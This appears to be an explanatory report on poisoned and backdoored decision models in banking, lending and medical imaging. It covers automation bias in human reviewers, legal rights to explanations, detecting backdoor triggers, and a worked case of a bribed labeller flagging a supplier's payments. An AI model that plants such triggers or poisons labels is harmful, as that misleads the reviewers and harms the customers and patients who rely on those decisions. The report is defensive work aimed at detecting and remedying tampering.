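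Stating the same result in odds shows how much the flag adds. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 1 to 199. A fraudulent payment is 80 times as likely to trigger a flag as a legitimate one (80% against 1%), so the flag raises the odds to 80 to 199. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. If poisoning raises the false-positive rate to 20% for a targeted group, the ratio for that group drops from 80 to 4. The odds after a flag are then 4 to 199, which means about 2% of the group's flags are correct.

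The bank's totals would barely change. If the group makes up 0.5% of customers, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 1.1%, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 29% to 27%. An analyst who knows from experience that nearly 30% of flags are correct will assume the same of flags on this group, although only 2% of those are correct.

Inaccurate alerts can go unnoticed even without an attacker. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were right, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors and nurses saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out how often the alerts were right overall.

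### Do reviewers catch wrong outputs?

Most organisations rely on an employee to catch a wrong flag. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table shows the effect of wrong suggestions on readers in both experiments.

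| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Very experienced readers resisted the false flags on brain scans but misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The brain-scan figures come from only 30 readings per group. The mammogram test used far more wrong suggestions than real software produces, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The test shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic. The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8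 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

Reviewers can also miss something because the software did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the software had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them, although the researchers had deliberately chosen a set with many software errors. A backdoor that hides tumours would also leave readers to find cancers that the software had not flagged.

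People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

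Fraud analysts have the same difficulty. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), professional analysts judged real online purchases. They were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the purchase data. Seeing the model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding an explanation of the score restored only part of the lost accuracy.

Half of the purchases in that test were fraudulent, far more than the analysts see at work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test with the same analysts and a realistic fraud rate of 15%, and measured the money lost to wrong decisions. According to *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), none of the three explanation methods improved on showing the score alone.

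In these experiments, the retailer's system approved purchases that scored below 500 out of 1,000 and rejected those above 617, so analysts mainly saw the uncertain cases in between. If a backdoor moves an honest customer's score to 700, or a fraudster's to 300, an analyst will probably never see the case.

Reviewers may also follow a model they know could be unfair. In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. One group received advice from a model that used gender and nationality, along with a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were as likely to follow this advice as another group was to follow advice from a model that didn't use gender or nationality.

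A reviewer can introduce an error when the model is right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lender who overrules a model's tentative approval because of personal prejudice. Sending only tentative predictions for review would also miss any backdoor that produces confident predictions.

### What makes review effective?

Reviewers should use evidence that did not come from the model to form a view before they see its answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 members of the public judged fictional criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from an invented AI system. When the advice was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged the case before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first.

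But the benefit mostly disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the advice and could change their answer. Only 43.2% then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. An organisation should therefore save the reviewer's first judgment and ask somebody else to resolve any disagreement with the model. The drawback is that seeing the model's advice first made people more accurate when the model was right.

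Reviewers also need time to check the model's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI outputs that are harder to check. An analyst who must clear 60 flags in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each, which is barely enough to call a customer and look at an invoice.

Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the model. Some of Gaudeul's participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers this guidance and data on their own performance. If a bank penalises analysts for every fraud they let through but not for wrongly blocking customers, the analysts have little reason to disagree with a flag.

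Reviewers who rarely disagree with a model may be deferring to it too much. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer too much, because the first covers all ratings and the second only the high-risk ones. A bank could test its reviewers directly by giving false high scores to payments it knows are legitimate, adding them to the queue, and counting how many the reviewers release.

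Other models can sometimes supply the independent evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT recommendations, half of them with planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Because the trial tested both cues together, the traffic light's contribution is unknown. Models from different companies may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

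### The right to an explanation in Europe

A customer may spot an error that the reviewer missed, but only if they know enough about the decision. The leading EU case on this point is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked the agency about her score, it gave her one that showed excellent credit, according to Langenbucher and Bauer's *Explaining Credit Scores*.

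The ruling requires the agency to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the explanation is meant to let people use their right under Article 22(3) of the GDPR to contest an automated decision.

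According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the Vienna court that referred the case would have gone further and required the agency to disclose the mathematical formula and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. That list could be the most useful disclosure for someone who suspects poisoning, because it might show that the agency had given similar people much better scores.

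Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It covers most of the stand-alone systems in Annex III, so it should help a refused borrower, but not a customer whose bank froze their account using a model that only detects financial fraud. It also doesn't cover diagnostic software that is high-risk only as a medical device. People probably can't rely on the right before December 2027, when the high-risk classification it depends on starts to apply to Annex III systems.

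Even with an explanation, it is hard to show that an employee merely followed the model. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove this in court.

### Notices and disputes in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, an American lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days, and must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy and to dispute errors. If the applicant disputes something, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.

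These duties are still in force, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew much of its guidance on them on 12 May 2025. The list in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes several documents that are relevant to poisoned models:

- a 2022 circular which, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, applied the notice duty to lenders that use complex algorithms
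- a 2023 circular on whether lenders could tick a standard reason that did not accurately describe why an AI model had refused someone
- a 2022 circular and two older bulletins on investigating disputes
- a 2021 opinion on matching people by name alone, the practice that led to the TransUnion lawsuit

The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out that the withdrawal notice did not criticise any specific interpretation. According to NCLC (2025), the CFPB's reasons were a policy against guidance that adds to firms' burdens and a plan to do less enforcement. A borrower can therefore still argue that vague reasons from a lender break the law, but with less official support.

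The CFPB does not seem to have withdrawn its October 2022 opinion on "facially false data". Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists the opinion, and it does not appear on the CFPB's list of withdrawn documents. The opinion concerns impossible entries, such as a debt older than the borrower, so it would not help against poisoned data that looks plausible.

A more basic limit is that the dispute process corrects data about a person, not the model that uses the data. If a borrower's income and debts are right but the model is poisoned, the agency can check every entry, find no mistake and close the dispute. A bank that freezes a deposit account because of its own fraud model usually doesn't have to send either kind of credit notice.

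### Why a true explanation can hide poisoning

Suppose a lender's model contains a backdoor that makes it refuse any application with three ordinary values: a loan for home repairs, a term of 36 months and two years in the current job. An applicant who meets all three gets this explanation: "The main reasons were the purpose of the loan and your time in your job. We would have approved a 48-month term." This is all true and sounds like normal lending policy. The lender's staff may also mistake it for normal policy, because an explanation tool describes what the model does without showing where that behavior came from.

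Langenbucher and Bauer note that a company can often choose among several true explanations, and a dishonest one can give whichever makes its model look best. Outsiders cannot easily check this choice without access to the model, so Langenbucher and Bauer suggest that a neutral body, perhaps a regulator, should inspect the model and produce the explanations.

To expose the backdoor, the applicant or an expert would need:

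- the exact values and score, and the version of the model that produced them
- permission to run altered applications through that version
- results for similar applicants, or a score from a model with different training data
- the training data and provenance records, to find out who added the false examples

If a trigger caused a refusal, the application already contains it, so an expert can look for it by changing one value at a time. In a table of 68 columns with ten values each, that takes only 612 tests, compared with about 50 million for a blind search. In the example, changing just the term, the purpose or the time in the job would suddenly turn the refusal into an approval. A score that jumps from one extreme to the other after such a small change is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove tampering, because ordinary models can also behave abruptly. The test could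 also miss a trigger designed to survive small changes.

### A decision process that doesn't trust the score

Because reviewers and explanations often fail, an organisation should not make a serious adverse decision based on a score alone. It should also have evidence from a source that does not share the model's training data, such as a call to the customer, the original invoice or a second scan, because a second model with the same backdoor would repeat the error.

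For example, suppose the bank calls every flagged customer on a number it already holds. The calls confirm 90% of the frauds but wrongly suggest fraud in 5% of the legitimate payments. If the calls' errors are unrelated to the model's, 360 of the 400 flagged frauds and about 50 of the 995 flagged legitimate payments remain blocked. This raises the share of blocks that are right from 29% to about 88%. In the poisoned group, the calls reduce the share of honest customers wrongly blocked from 20% to 1%. But only about 27% of the remaining blocks in that group are right, so the bank would need more evidence before closing an account.

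The bank can also begin with steps that are easy to undo, and require stronger evidence for steps with more serious consequences. The following table gives one possible design.

| Step | Evidence needed | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | A flag | The hold expires after a short fixed period |
| Block payments to new recipients | A flag, and the bank can't reach the customer | Wages, rent and regular bills continue |
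| Freeze the account | Evidence from outside the model | A senior employee reviews the freeze within two working days |
| Close the account or share a fraud record | Enough evidence for a finding of fraud | The customer can reply first, where the law allows |

In money-laundering cases, the bank may not be allowed to tell the customer about a report, so it would have to look for evidence from sources other than the customer.

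Checking flags also doesn't catch cases that the model wrongly passes. In a hospital, the dangerous output may be "clear", so a radiologist should ideally read the scan before seeing the model's result. If there aren't enough radiologists to do this for every scan, they can at least read a random sample without the software, although a small sample will probably miss a rarely triggered backdoor.

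Finally, the organisation should log each decision, including the model version, the input values at that moment, the score and threshold, the reviewer's first judgment, the other evidence and everyone who received the result. It should keep the log for as long as the decision can affect someone. The AI Act's six-month minimum for automatic logs is much too short for a British fraud record that can last six years. Because the logs contain personal data, the organisation should restrict access to them and delete them once the decision can no longer affect anyone.

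### After the organisation discovers tampering

The organisation should first suspend the poisoned model and use a safe earlier version or manual checks. It can then search the logs for every decision that involved an affected version, including those that an employee approved.

Running old cases through a clean model can show which ones to examine first. In the earlier example, a poisoned model that screened a million payments would flag about 1,015 from the targeted group, and a clean version would flag about 70 of those. The other 945 deserve urgent attention. But the bank should not use the clean model's score as the new decision, since that would repeat the mistake of letting a score decide the case. An employee should re-examine the evidence, and the customer should not have to prove that tampering caused the result.

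The organisation should tell people what it decided, that somebody had tampered with the model, and when they will get a new decision. It should not wait for them to ask for one, because most won't know a model was involved. If an attacker has altered personal data, the GDPR normally also requires a report to the data protection authority within 72 hours, and a notice to the people affected if the risk to them is high.

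Where the law allows, appeal deadlines should restart when the person receives this notice. Some public agencies cannot reopen decisions after a fixed time, so legislators may need to create an exception for tampering.

Wrongly favourable results need different treatment. A hospital should reread scans that the model marked as clear, starting with those of patients most at risk from delay. A lender that finds a wrongly approved loan should not assume that the borrower was involved in the poisoning, and may have no right to cancel the contract.

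After an organisation corrects its own file, other companies may still have copies of the error. The GDPR generally requires the organisation to tell them about the correction. In the United States, a consumer who wins a dispute can ask the credit agency to send the correction to anyone who received the report in the past six months, or two years if the report was for employment. The organisation must also correct the label in its training data.

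### What does this cost?

After the calls in the earlier example, the bank would release 40 frauds that it would otherwise have stopped, along with about 945 honest payments, or 24 for each extra fraud. If each call took ten minutes, all 1,395 would take about 29 eight-hour shifts. The bank could reduce the work by asking customers to confirm small payments in its app and calling only about large ones, though an attacker who controlled a customer's phone could confirm a fraudulent payment in the app.

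Whether this is worthwhile depends on whose losses the bank counts. The retailer's measure used by Amarasinghe and colleagues includes lost sales and future business from wrongly rejected customers, but not the harm to those customers. Someone who can't pay rent because of a frozen account may lose much more than the bank does. But a fraud the bank lets through may also have a victim, who can lose their savings if the thief isn't blocked quickly. These harms are a good reason to allow short holds on a flag alone and to require better evidence for longer ones.

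### One frozen account

Suppose Ana, a self-employed decorator, tries to pay £4,200 to a new supplier. Her bank's fraud model gives the payment a score of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.80. A contractor who labels the bank's training data took a bribe from the supplier's competitor and taught the model to flag payments to the supplier.

The bank holds the payment and calls Ana, but she is working and doesn't answer. On Wednesday she tries again, and the model flags the second payment too. A hurried analyst treats the second flag as confirmation of the first, freezes her account and files a shared fraud record. On Thursday, another bank sees the record and refuses Ana a credit card. The process above would not have allowed the freeze or the fraud record, because both flags came from the same model.

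Ana complains on Friday morning. The bank explains that the payment was unusually large and went to a new recipient, which is true and sounds reasonable. A senior analyst who has not seen the score reads the invoice, speaks to Ana and contacts the supplier's bank, which has held the account for 11 years without a fraud report. The analyst unfreezes Ana's account that afternoon, releases the payment, withdraws the fraud record and refunds the fee for a missed van payment. The bank still thinks it has corrected an ordinary false positive.

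In June, the complaints team notices that 31 customers with frozen accounts had all tried to pay the same supplier. Investigators trace the false labels to the contractor and find that they affected versions 38 to 43. The bank suspends the model and uses its logs to find every decision that those versions influenced, including Ana's. It also finds that the second bank saw the fraud record before the correction. Ana's bank writes to her and to the second bank, which reconsiders her application without the record. Her bank changes the labels on her two payments from "fraud" to "legitimate" before it trains the next version.
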